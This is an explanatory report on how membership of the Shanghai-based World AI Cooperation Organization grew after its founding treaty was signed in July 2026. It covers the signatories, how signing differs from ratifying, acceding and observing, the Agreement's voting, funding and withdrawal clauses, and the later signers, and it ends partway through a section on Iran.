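# How membership of the World AI Cooperation Organization grew after its founding in July 2026

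## From China's proposal to the signing by 29 countries, July 2025 to July 2026

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, outside the United Nations system. China's government proposed it in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding treaty, the Agreement on the Establishment of WAICO ("the Agreement"), and more governments have signed since.

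Officials and newspapers mostly measure WAICO's size by counting signatures, but a government that signs a treaty of this kind has usually not yet bound itself to it.

### What the organization is for

WAICO's official purpose is broad enough that almost any government could endorse it. According to the summary of the Agreement in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), WAICO is to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep the technology developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The day after the signing, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, was a little more specific, giving three purposes: AI development that puts people first, help for the Global South (developing countries, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America) so that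 no new "AI divide" opens, and support for the UN's leading role in the field (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres*, 2026).

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) describes something closer to a work programme. SESEC is a project that represents European standards bodies in China. By its account, WAICO's first priority is capacity building, which means training people and strengthening institutions, through joint research, policy exchanges and better access to AI services. WAICO is also meant to match countries that need AI applications with those that can supply them, and to help carry out the UN's existing digital and development goals.

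The RCC, which groups the communications authorities of former Soviet states, emphasizes different functions. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making systems work with one another, and supporting open-source software. Both lists can be right, but the functions they describe have different consequences for members. A training scheme costs a poor country very little, while common technical standards can tie it to whichever suppliers already meet them, and China is plainly the largest AI supplier among WAICO's signatories. SESEC leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or the spread of Chinese-led standards.

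Outside analysts mostly describe WAICO as a counterweight. In DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China called it China's bid to compete with the United States on global AI governance and a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. She contrasted it with the Global Partnership on AI, an older group that works from the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies. Schaefer thought the offer was more attractive than China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies, which have not done especially well, but said she would not believe it had traction until a broader range of countries signed on.

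### A year without a declared member

Premier Li Qiang, China's head of government, announced the proposal on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. It built on the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that President Xi Jinping issued in 2023. The proposal came three days after the Trump administration published a plan to expand American AI exports to allies, and Washington was already restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Li did not name the United States, but according to the Reuters report reproduced in the forum post *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation*, he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and complained that global AI governance was fragmented. Sobhan (2025), in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*, noted that Li also criticised monopolistic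 control and called for open access.

At that point, countries had little to join. *Nation boosts global AI governance* (Cao, 2025) reported that China was "tentatively" considering Shanghai for the headquarters, and that Vice-Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said the country was ready to discuss arrangements with others willing to take part. Ma spoke of a platform for cooperation on innovation and for common development. The same conference adopted a Global AI Governance Action Plan, a separate document that did not involve membership.

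Xi took up the proposal himself on 1 November 2025, in Gyeongju, South Korea, at the leaders' meeting of APEC, the forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies. He described a broader role for the organization than Ma had, hoping that it would supply "public goods on AI" through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards (Xi, 2025, *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future*). These were Xi's first comments on the initiative, according to *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at APEC*, a Reuters dispatch carried by DZRH News (2025). The United States had rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies, and Donald Trump had left South Korea before the summit, after a bilateral meeting with Xi. Xi therefore spoke in Trump's absence to several governments that might plausibly join. Besides China, three APEC members (Indonesia, Malaysia and Russia)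 signed the Agreement on 16 July 2026, and Brunei and Vietnam followed at the end of that month.

The next public step came on 17 June 2026, at a government press conference in Beijing on a white paper about global governance. China was stepping up preparations and welcomed all parties, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The state broadcaster CGTN still described the Shanghai headquarters as tentative. Neither account listed members or gave a date for the signing, which took place four weeks later.

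Chinese accounts of this period stress how warmly other countries received the idea. According to Fudan University's article, participants at the 2025 conference, including ministerial-level officials from more than 30 countries, spoke highly of it. This praise did not commit any country to joining, and AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reported that no country had formally announced membership before the ceremony. Governments must still have been talking in private, since 29 delegations would not have arrived ready to sign a treaty they had only just seen. There is no public record of what those talks were like, who dropped out of them or what China offered. One hint is that the project sped up after China and Zambia promoted AI capacity building at UN headquarters in New York, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based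 AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Zambia was among the July signatories.

### The ceremony of 16 July 2026

The signing took place in Shanghai on the eve of the 2026 World AI Conference. A week earlier, at a UN meeting on AI governance, American officials had argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Chinese officials had presented their country's cheap, open-source models as a public good, according to Reuters reporting cited in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

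Wang Yi signed for China. The foreign ministry named five other signers, of quite different kinds:

- Kazakhstan sent Zhaslan Madiyev, a deputy prime minister who is also minister of artificial intelligence and digital development.
- Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister who is also foreign minister, Thongsavanh Phomvihane and Mohammad Ishaq Dar.
- Indonesia sent Airlangga Hartarto, its coordinating minister for economic affairs.
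- Russia sent Maxim Oreshkin, deputy chief of staff in the presidential office.

The signers that the ministry named are senior, but none is a head of state or government. Their mix of portfolios suggests that some governments treated WAICO as foreign policy and others as economic or technology policy.

The 29 signatories, in the regional grouping that SESEC uses, were:

| Region | Number | Signatories on 16 July 2026 |
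|---|---|---|
| Asia (counting Russia) | 13 | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
| Africa | 10 | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Europe | 2 | Belarus, Serbia |

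News reports that give the number of Asian countries as 12 count Russia separately, which doesn't change the total. China's foreign ministry calls all 29 countries "founding members". It has since given the same title to later signatories, beginning with the eight countries that signed at the end of July.

Six of the 29 countries are former Soviet republics and five are in Southeast Asia. An Asian diplomat told Reuters, as relayed by TNW, that China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia through AI capacity building and presented itself as speaking for countries left behind in the AI race. That fits the list reasonably well, but it does not explain signatories such as Brazil, a large economy with plenty of other forums open to it.

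Many more governments came to Shanghai than signed. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reported official representation from 102 countries and international organizations. Because that figure combines countries with organizations, it can't be used to calculate the share of countries that signed. Thailand is the clearest case of a country that attended but did not sign the Agreement. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) lists its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, alongside the president of Kazakhstan and the prime minister of Cambodia, whose countries both signed.

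Xi made the formal announcement on 17 July, in his opening address. It was his first appearance in person at the conference, as Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, noted. "WAICO has come into being in Shanghai," said Xi (2026), in *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, who called it a milestone in the history of AI. He followed this with offers of aid over the next five years:

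- 5,000 places for developing countries in AI training and seminar programmes;
- centres for applying AI, to be set up with six regional and political groupings, among them the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations;
- the use by 30 countries of MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that relies on AI.

Xi did not make any of this conditional on membership. The training places are for "developing countries" in general, and the centres go to groupings that include many states outside WAICO. As the speech is worded, a government could stay out and still send its officials to the courses. This weakens the simple explanation that China traded aid for signatures, though Chinese officials could still favour signatories when they hand out the places.

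### Guterres in Shanghai

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, posed for photographs with the signatories, and spoke at the conference the next day. His presence mattered a good deal for an organization outside the UN system, founded by one of the two leading AI powers without the other.

Guterres's endorsement was narrower than some of the coverage implies. In the press release *Secretary-General*, Guterres (2026) gave WAICO half a sentence, calling it the "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. He then discussed the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology, and said that every nation needs a seat at the table. In his next sentence, he identified that table as the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's own forum, which had met for the first time that month in Geneva. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*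 (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, printed the remarks about WAICO and the seat in consecutive paragraphs but left out the sentence about Geneva. Readers could easily conclude that Guterres had meant a seat at WAICO.

Guterres may have gone further in his private meeting with Wang Yi than in his speech. According to China's account, he spoke highly of the initiative and said that the UN would support WAICO in playing an important role. That account deserves less weight than the UN's text of the speech because it is the host's record of a private conversation. Even by China's account, Guterres offered to support WAICO as an organization outside the UN.

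### What smaller founders expected

Minette Libom Li Likeng, the minister of posts and telecommunications, signed for Cameroon. The country's telecommunications regulator, ART, then explained the decision in *Cameroon Joins the Founding States of WAICO* (2026). ART presented membership as a step in a national strategy to build a legal framework for AI, write training courses and develop Cameroon's own computing infrastructure. It also expected WAICO to harmonize public policies and share the benefits of AI fairly. It mentioned no sum of money, project or date.

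In Lesotho, a kingdom of some two million people, the news came largely from the Chinese embassy in Maseru, which posted a note of congratulations. In *Lesotho joins WAICO as founding member* (2026), the Lesotho Tribune expected opportunities for technical cooperation, skills development and a role in international AI policy. The government had issued no statement on what it would do next, and nobody had announced a project involving the country.

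Cambodian Prime Minister Hun Manet told the conference that developing countries needed practical results, such as wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan, another founding member, offered to host a WAICO regional office for Central Asia.

Computing power would be the most expensive of these hopes to fulfil. Xi pledged training, application centres and weather warnings, but he did not promise anyone chips or computing time. Hun Manet's request was therefore still unmet when the conference closed.

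### Signing, ratifying, acceding and observing

Treaty law separates several acts that news reports tend to run together under the word "joining". An invented country, Belmora, can show the difference.

Belmora wants to enter an organization whose founding treaty requires ratification. It sends its digital minister to the ceremony. Only a head of state, a head of government or a foreign minister can sign a treaty on the strength of office alone, as WIPO, the World Intellectual Property Organization, explains in its glossary of treaty terms. The digital minister needs a document known as full powers, in which the government names the person who may act for it. (By that rule Wang, Thongsavanh and Dar needed no such paper in Shanghai, while Oreshkin and Libom Li Likeng ordinarily would have.)

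Once the minister has signed, Belmora is a signatory, but the treaty does not yet bind it. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, this kind of signature shows that a state is willing to continue the process and entitles it to ratify later. It also obliges Belmora to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Belmora need not yet carry out the treaty's terms, such as paying a member's contribution. Some treaties bind a state as soon as it signs, but governments mostly keep that method for routine matters between two countries.

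Ratification is the step by which Belmora consents to be bound. After signing, the government has time to obtain approval at home, often from parliament, and to pass any laws it needs. Even after parliament approves, Belmora must normally deliver a formal document, the instrument of ratification, to the depositary, which is the government or organization that looks after the treaty's papers. Unless the treaty has a different rule, this deposit establishes Belmora's consent internationally. It may come within weeks or after many years. A new government may decide never to make it, but Belmora would still be listed as a signatory.

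Even a prompt ratification may have no immediate effect, because the treaty must first enter into force, or become binding on the states that have consented to it. Treaties among many countries commonly require a minimum number of consents for this. If the number is ten and Belmora is the third to ratify, it must wait for seven more. The treaty then binds those ten states, but not a country that signed on the same day as Belmora and has yet to ratify.

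By these standards, Xi's statement on 17 July that WAICO had "come into being" was political, because 29 governments had signed but none had ratified. In November 2026, China became the first to approve ratification (Yicai, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026).

If Belmora missed the ceremony and the signing period has ended, it may still be able to accede, which means consenting to be bound in a single international step, without signing first. Accession has the same legal effect as ratification, but it is possible only if the treaty allows it or the states concerned agree. Writers on WAICO often use the word loosely. Cameroon's regulator called the signature in Shanghai an "accession", and SESEC described the eight countries that signed later in July as "acceding".

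Belmora could also ask to be an observer instead of a member. Observers take part in an organization's work without full membership, and what they may do varies by organization. At WIPO, the assemblies of member states decide on such requests, and most observers are organizations, not governments. In WAICO, the Council, where members make decisions, will decide. According to SESEC's summary of the Agreement, observer status is open to any non-member state and to intergovernmental organizations.

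## The terms of membership in the founding agreement

Two commentaries are based on the text of the Agreement, which has at least 17 articles. Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, goes through it article by article and quotes a few phrases (Magliveras, 2026). SESEC's much shorter summary lists among its sources a copy of the Agreement on the website of the Digital Watch Observatory, which tracks digital policy. The two commentaries agree wherever they overlap. Only Magliveras covers voting, money, entry into force and withdrawal, and only SESEC covers observers, so the account of each of those terms relies on a single commentary.

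Magliveras makes two arithmetic errors about voting under the WAICO agreement. He also wrote in August 2026 that nobody had ratified the Council of Europe's convention on AI, although the European Union had ratified it in May. These errors are no particular reason to doubt his account of WAICO's own clauses, since they concern only his calculations and another treaty.

### Who may join

Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no criteria, according to Magliveras. A government does not need an AI law, an AI industry or a particular level of income. SESEC also reports that any state can join, and the outlet BRICS Africa Channel reports that WAICO "shall be open to all countries".

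Any state may apply to join, but the Council must approve its application. Magliveras mentions no special majority for admissions. If there is none, the Council's ordinary rule applies, which is consensus where possible and otherwise a two-thirds vote. One opposed member could then delay an admission, but blocking it would take more than a third of those voting.

Countries that signed the agreement probably join on different terms from countries that did not. Suppose that Belmora, an invented country, signed in July 2026. It would become a member by ratifying, and it should not need permission, because the first ratifications have to arrive before there is a Council to ask. If Belmora had not signed, it would have to accede under Article 10(3), with the Council's approval. Magliveras does not spell out this contrast, but it is hard to see how else the clauses could work. On this reading,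 a country that signed can ratify later without the Council's approval, and neither commentary mentions a deadline for doing so.

Only states can be members, which seems to exclude the European Union as a body, though not its member governments. The EU does join some treaties in its own right. One is the convention on AI, human rights and democracy that the Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the EU, opened for signature in September 2024. The Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists the EU's ratification as 15 May 2026.

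Magliveras expects that the EU and others with their own binding AI rules will never be interested in WAICO. That may be right about the EU, whose AI Act dates from 2024, but it is less convincing as a general rule. Georgia signed the European convention in September 2024 and WAICO's Agreement at the end of July 2026, so at least one government saw no conflict between the two.

### What "founding member" means

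A country becomes a founding member by signing the agreement, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. BRICS Africa Channel said the same of South Africa after Blade Nzimande, the minister of science, technology and innovation, signed for the country. Countries did not need parliamentary approval before receiving the title.

Neither Magliveras nor SESEC reports a clause that defines "founding member" or sets a deadline for becoming one. The list stayed open after the ceremony, however. The foreign ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records more signatures on 31 July, and by November there were 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

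The Agreement may set a signing period and count every country that signs during it as a founder. Or China may extend the title as a courtesy to countries that sign early enough. The difference matters for judging how keen the later signatories were, because a deadline would have given hesitant governments a reason to hurry.

In his account of votes, contributions and the chair, Magliveras mentions no privileges for founders, such as reserved seats or extra votes. Founders do get a signatory's place without having to apply, and the chance to ratify before others do.

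### Three ratifications

Under Article 15, the Agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, equal to about a tenth of the 29 original signatories. Magliveras does not mention a waiting period after the third ratification, although many treaties have one.

On 6 November 2026, China's legislature decided to ratify the agreement. The decision is a single sentence and contains no reservation, which is a statement that exempts a country from a term or changes how the term applies to it. China has therefore not asked for any exception to the terms it is inviting others to accept.

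Magliveras thinks the low threshold should allow WAICO to start early, without waiting for dozens of parliaments. He presumes the organizers hope that all the signatories will ratify almost at once and that many other countries will accede soon afterwards, but he finds no guarantee of either. He thinks WAICO's future will be "in the balance" if the number of members does not rise well beyond three.

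The low threshold also affects who writes the rules. The Agreement leaves much for the Council to settle, including its own rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of members' contributions. The Council will also elect the chairperson and can create subsidiary bodies and working groups. Only members sit on the Council, so if Kenya or Brazil, for example, ratified two years after the first three countries, it might find these matters already decided. This gives governments that worry about technical standards a good reason to join early, though it may not matter to those that mainly want places on training courses.

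### How the Council votes

Article 5 creates just two organs. The Council makes the decisions and the Secretariat carries them out, as SESEC also reports. The Council's annual plenary session elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", but Magliveras found no details of what the chairperson may do. Neither commentary explains who appoints the head of the Secretariat. This is a significant gap because the members might meet only once a year, and the permanent staff in Shanghai could have a lot of influence between meetings.

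Article 7 sets out the voting procedure in three steps:

1. At least two-thirds of all member states must attend, or the Council cannot decide anything.
2. The members present try to reach consensus, which normally means that nobody formally objects.
3. If consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting.

The numbers depend heavily on how many signatories have ratified. The table applies the rule to four sizes of membership, assuming nobody who attends abstains. Three is the smallest possible membership at the start, and ten is an arbitrary middle case. Membership would be 29 if all the original signatories ratified, and 38 if all the founding members counted in November did.

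| Member states | Must attend | Votes to pass if only that many attend | Votes to pass if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives slightly different figures. He says that with 29 members, 13 votes would carry a decision, but 13 out of 20 is 65%, just short of two-thirds. He also warns that with three members, two could meet and one could then decide alone. But two-thirds of two votes is 1.33, so both would have to vote in favour. One country could still decide alone if the other abstained, provided that the Council's rules treat an abstaining member as not voting, as international organizations usually do.

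Even with that correction, Magliveras's underlying worry is valid. Two governments could take decisions in the name of a world organization, which would then be hard to tell from a bilateral arrangement.

He describes no veto and no weighted voting. If the Agreement has neither, China has one vote, the same as Lesotho, and in a Council of three the other two members could outvote it. They would probably be reluctant to, because China proposed WAICO and hosts it. Formally equal votes still give smaller members something to bargain with, especially once they hold a third of the votes.

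Growth also makes the Council harder to convene. With 29 members, ten absences would stop it from deciding anything. With 38 members, 26 delegations must attend, and some of the signatories are small or poor countries for which sending an official to Shanghai every year is a significant expense. A country that ratifies and then stops attending would make a quorum harder to reach than one that never ratifies, because the quorum depends on the number of members.

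### Observers

The Council admits observers, so nobody can formally become one until the Agreement is in force and the Council has met. This applies to Bangladesh, which announced in August 2026 that it would join as an observer.

SESEC's wording covers non-member states and organizations made up of states. It does not mention companies, universities or campaign groups, which own or study much of the technology WAICO is supposed to spread. They might still take part through the working groups the Council can set up, though neither commentary describes who may join them.

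Both accounts also omit whether observers may speak or make proposals, whether they pay, whether they can use WAICO's services, and whether the Council can end the arrangement. Without these details, readers cannot judge how much less an observer gets than a member. A signatory whose parliament is slow to ratify remains a non-member state, so on SESEC's wording it could apparently ask to observe in the meantime.

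### Who pays

Members pay annual contributions under Article 9. The Council will set them using a scale based on each country's contribution class in the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The UPU has ten classes, plus one for its least developed members. The Council may also consider a country's level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose the postal model. It may have appealed to them because members could use an existing ranking of countries instead of negotiating a new one.

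As far as Magliveras reports, the Agreement fixes no amounts, so a government that signed in July 2026 could not have known how much it would owe. The amount also depends on who else ratifies. Suppose each class corresponds to a number of shares in the budget, and Belmora holds one share. If the members together hold 50 shares, Belmora pays 2% of the budget. If more countries ratify and the total rises to 200, it pays 0.5%. Poor countries therefore have some reason to let richer ones ratify first, although joining early has the advantage of being present when the Council writes its rules.

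Besides members' contributions, Article 9 allows WAICO to accept money from governments, international organizations, corporations, individuals and other entities. (Magliveras presumes that "governments" means those of non-members, since members already pay.) The Council must approve each contribution, and the contribution must not restrict or distort WAICO's purposes and functions. An AI company could therefore help fund WAICO, whose tasks include aligning technical standards, if two-thirds of the voting members approved. The latter requirement is meant to prevent such donations from buying influence, but on Magliveras's account the obvious body to judge whether they have done so is the Council, which also has an interest in accepting the money.

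WAICO may also earn income through "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects". Magliveras takes this to mean it can sell services to members, outsiders or other international organizations. If it earned much this way, it would depend less on contributions, and therefore less on how many signatories ratify.

### Whether members have to regulate AI

The only concrete obligation Magliveras names is to pay the contributions. Neither commentary reports any duty to pass an AI law, license AI models or ban particular uses.

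Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes. Two of them, AI that puts people first and a narrower AI divide, match what Wang Yi said in July. The other two are to expand cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, and to address the risks of AI collectively while promoting safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy systems. Lingua Sinica's *China and 28 Nations Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* puts the first purpose more strongly, saying that WAICO commits its members to a "people-centered approach". Magliveras reads the phrase as part of the organization's aims. A member that ignored it would be acting against those aims, but it is hard to say what specific act would break the treaty.

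Article 3 lists WAICO's functions. SESEC and the RCC described WAICO's work so differently because each had picked out part of this article. Besides the functions they listed, such as providing a platform for matching supply and demand and harmonizing technical standards, the article covers aligning development strategies and governance rules. WAICO is also to cooperate with other international organizations and promote convergence with the UN's work on AI governance.

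Article 3 also restricts WAICO to civilian AI, so members do not have to discuss or limit autonomous weapons or military intelligence there. This probably made signing easier for countries with large armed forces, including Russia and China, but it leaves some of the most serious risks of AI to other forums.

The alignment of governance rules and standards is the part most likely to grow into regulation. Magliveras suggests that WAICO could one day produce binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. He thinks the UN could then hardly leave WAICO out. Neither the UN's Global Dialogue nor its new scientific panel on AI can make binding law, and he sees no discussion at the UN of a treaty to regulate AI.

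This is possible, but Magliveras does not cite a clause that makes the Council's decisions binding on members that vote against them. An international organization has only the powers that its members give it, and the verbs in Article 3, as he paraphrases them, are weak: align, coordinate, promote and share. If the Council adopted a standard for testing medical AI by 20 votes to nine, a binding decision would take some control over their own hospitals away from the nine, whereas they could ignore a recommendation. Treating the Council's decisions as recommendations fits the reported wording better, and would also help explain why so many governments with such different legal systems were able to sign.

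### How a member leaves

Article 17 lets a member withdraw by giving written notice and naming a date at least a year ahead. If Belmora gave notice on 1 March 2029, it would remain a member until at least 1 March 2030. Leaving does not cancel obligations that have already arisen under the Agreement, so Belmora would still have to pay any contributions it owed.

Magliveras calls the rule on outstanding obligations customary in treaties that establish international organizations. He mentions no penalty for leaving or requirement to give reasons. He also does not report what happens if withdrawals leave fewer than three members, a real possibility in an organization that started with exactly three.

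### What China offered alongside

Neither Magliveras nor SESEC describes a clause that obliges China to provide training, computing power or any money beyond its own contribution. The training places and other aid that Xi offered in a speech in July 2026 are promises by the Chinese government. China could change them without amending the Agreement, and WAICO's other members would have no vote on the change.

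Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026), published by a body that promotes trade between China and Portuguese-speaking countries, lists technological exchanges and joint research among WAICO's aims. The organization's Council would still have to choose the projects and find the money for them.

One benefit, the matching platform in Article 3, does appear to depend on membership. Magliveras describes it as working "among Member States". If the Council takes that literally, a health ministry in a member country could use the platform to find a supplier of diagnostic software, but a ministry in a country that had signed and not ratified could not. The Council might well decide to let non-members use it too, particularly observers.

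China could also tie its aid to membership later by running the training courses through WAICO. It had announced no such plan by November 2026. That month, according to EconoTimes, China said WAICO would focus on practical partnerships and building capacity in the Global South.

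## Eight more signatures on 30 and 31 July 2026

Eight more countries signed the Agreement two weeks after the signing in Shanghai on 16 July, raising the number of signatories from 29 to 37. Dominica signed on Thursday, 30 July. Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on Friday, 31 July.

This was a much quieter occasion than the first, when Wang Yi signed for China with the UN secretary-general present. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a two-paragraph notice late on Friday evening, in which it named only one Chinese official, assistant foreign minister Liu Bin. The ministry did not explain in the notice why any of the eight had waited to sign.

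### Who signed for each country

| Country | Date | Signer | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominica | 30 July | Martin Charles | Ambassador to China |
| Brunei | 31 July | Mohammed Riza bin Mohammed Yunos | Minister of transport and infocommunications |
| Togo | 31 July | Cina Lawson | Minister of public service efficiency and digital transformation |
| Iran | 31 July | Abdolreza Rahmani Fazli | Ambassador to China |
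| Sudan | 31 July | Omer Eisa Ahmed | Ambassador to China |
| Vietnam | 31 July | Hoang Van Tuan | Chargé d'affaires ad interim in China |
| Georgia | 31 July | Paata Kalandadze | Ambassador to China |
| Tanzania | 31 July | Suleiman Haji Suleiman | Ambassador to China |

Liu received the representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam together and witnessed their signatures. Georgia and Tanzania signed on the same day, but the notice does not list their ambassadors at Liu's meeting. Dominica had signed the day before, so there were at least two separate signings and perhaps as many as four. They probably took place in Beijing, where six of the eight signers were posted, although the notice names no city.

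The table uses the names from the ministry's English text. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), another English version of the notice, gives different names for three of the signers: Pengiran Dato Shamhary for Brunei, Omer Mohamed Ahmed Siddig for Sudan and Khamis Omar Suleiman for Tanzania. The Chinese text, which Yicai carried that evening, prints only one short name for each person. For Brunei it prints a rendering of "Riza", which supports the ministry's version. "Omar" and "Suleiman" would fit either version, so for Sudan and Tanzania the table follows the ministry's text because it is more authoritative. Fudan's translator may have worked from the Chinese and had to supply the full names.

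Fudan's version also refers to the "Dominican Ambassador", which could mislead readers about which country signed, because English uses "Dominican" for both Dominica and the Dominican Republic. The signatory was Dominica, an island state of about 70,000 people in the eastern Caribbean. Chinese has separate names for the two countries, Duominike for Dominica and Duominijia for the Dominican Republic, and Yicai's text uses Duominike. The ministry's English notice uses Dominica's full name, "Commonwealth of Dominica".

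### What a signer's rank shows

Two ministers, five ambassadors and one chargé d'affaires signed. Their ranks are a poor guide to how enthusiastic their countries were.

None of the eight was a head of state, a head of government or a foreign minister, so each needed full powers, a document from their government authorising them to sign. With it, a chargé's signature has the same legal effect as a minister's. Somebody senior in each capital had probably approved the signature beforehand, because an embassy cannot normally sign a treaty on its own initiative.

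Mohammed Riza and Lawson are both ministers with digital technology in their portfolios, which suggests that the officials who would deal with WAICO's training and technology were involved from the start. Both also had to travel to China, though they may have been there on other business. The other six countries used diplomats who were already in Beijing, which was inexpensive and convenient and does not imply that they were less interested in WAICO.

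Vietnam's case looks the weakest on paper because its signatory, Hoang Van Tuan, was a chargé d'affaires ad interim. A diplomat in that role runs an embassy while the ambassador is away or the post is vacant, so the choice of signatory mostly reflects who was available. At most, it suggests that Vietnam preferred signing that Friday to waiting for an ambassador.

A government's actions after signing are much better evidence of commitment than its signature. Of the 21 states that had signed the founding agreement of the IMC, another intergovernmental organization that China hosts, only eight had completed ratification or an equivalent step by 5 June 2026 (IMC, 2026). Those eight became its members and make up its Council.

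### Vietnam

Vietnam, with about 100 million people, is the most populous of the eight. It is close to China in some respects, as both have communist governments, but their rival claims in the South China Sea cause tension. VietNamNet reported that the two countries had signed 32 cooperation documents, including a plan for cooperation between the ruling parties from 2026 to 2030, a customs agreement, and paperwork for a feasibility study of a railway from Lao Cai, on the Chinese border, through Hanoi to the port of Hai Phong.

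Another document covers cooperation under the Global Security Initiative, a set of Chinese principles on international security. WAICO grew out of a similar Chinese initiative on AI. Vietnam is therefore willing to sign up to projects that are part of Xi's wider programme, as well as to practical deals on trains and customs.

In January 2026, Vietnam also became a founding member of the Peace Council, better known in English as the Board of Peace, whose members include the United States, according to Modern.az's *9 more countries became founders of the Peace Council* (2026). The article lists six other WAICO signatories as members: Belarus, Cambodia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Uzbekistan.

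This overlap suggests that joining WAICO does not necessarily mean choosing China over the United States. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), a bulletin by the internet-policy scholar Wolfgang Kleinwächter, reports that commentators see WAICO as China's response to Pax Silica, a US initiative with 25 member states. That may well describe China's motive, but it fits Vietnam's less well, because a government that joins both powers' organizations is more plausibly trying to keep its options open with both.

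It is less clear why Vietnam missed the first ceremony. The Vietnamese press had covered WAICO without evident hostility. On 21 July, *Tổ chức Hợp tác Trí tuệ nhân tạo thế giới* (Gia Bảo, 2026) reported the founding by 29 countries, under a headline about WAICO's expected role in advancing global AI governance. The government does not appear to have explained its timing. Its approval process may have taken until late July, or it may have wanted to see who else signed, and five other Southeast Asian countries had done so by then. In either case, Vietnam lost very little by waiting two weeks, since WAICO had no Council yet and had taken no decisions.

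Under Vietnam's constitution, the National Assembly ratifies treaties on membership of "important" international organizations. If the government puts WAICO in that category, Vietnam, which signed on 31 July, will need a vote of the Assembly before it can become a member.

### Georgia

Of the signatories, Georgia least fits the common picture of WAICO as a group of countries outside Europe's system of rules. Before Georgia signed, a commentary published by Ludovika, a Hungarian university, argued that the European Union's approach to regulating AI was unlikely to be compatible with WAICO. It added that the wider European sphere was also missing, because the Council of Europe promotes AI regulation based on human rights.

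The second claim was already a little too strong, because Serbia, which belongs to the Council of Europe, had signed on 16 July. Georgia became the second Council of Europe member to sign. It had also signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024.

Legally, a country can easily join both treaties. The European convention is meant to make governments protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI systems are used, and the WAICO Agreement contains almost no obligations that could conflict with that. Ludovika's argument is about political values, and it applies better to the EU, which has its own AI law to defend, than to a country on Europe's edge that is looking for partners.

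Georgia's recent foreign policy fits the same pattern. Georgia announced a strategic partnership with China in 2023. In November 2024 its government postponed EU accession talks until the end of 2028, and the United States suspended its strategic partnership with Georgia. Signing a Chinese-led treaty in 2026 was therefore less of a departure for Georgia than it would have been five years earlier.

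None of this explains the two-week delay, because Georgia's relations with China and the West were the same on 16 July as on 31 July. Approval in Tbilisi may have been slow, or the invitation may have come late. Georgia's constitution requires parliament to ratify treaties by which the country joins an international organization, so parliament must still decide whether to ratify this one.

### Iran

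Iran signed during a confrontation with the United States. On 17 June, Donald Trump, Iranian president Masoud Pezeshkian and Pakistan's prime minister had signed a preliminary agreement to end the war, according to NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026). But when the Beijing news site Qianlong posted the notice about WAICO in the early hours of 1 August, headlines alongside it reported that an Iranian authority had suspended passage through the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for the Gulf's oil, and that the US military had rerouted 24 merchant ships.

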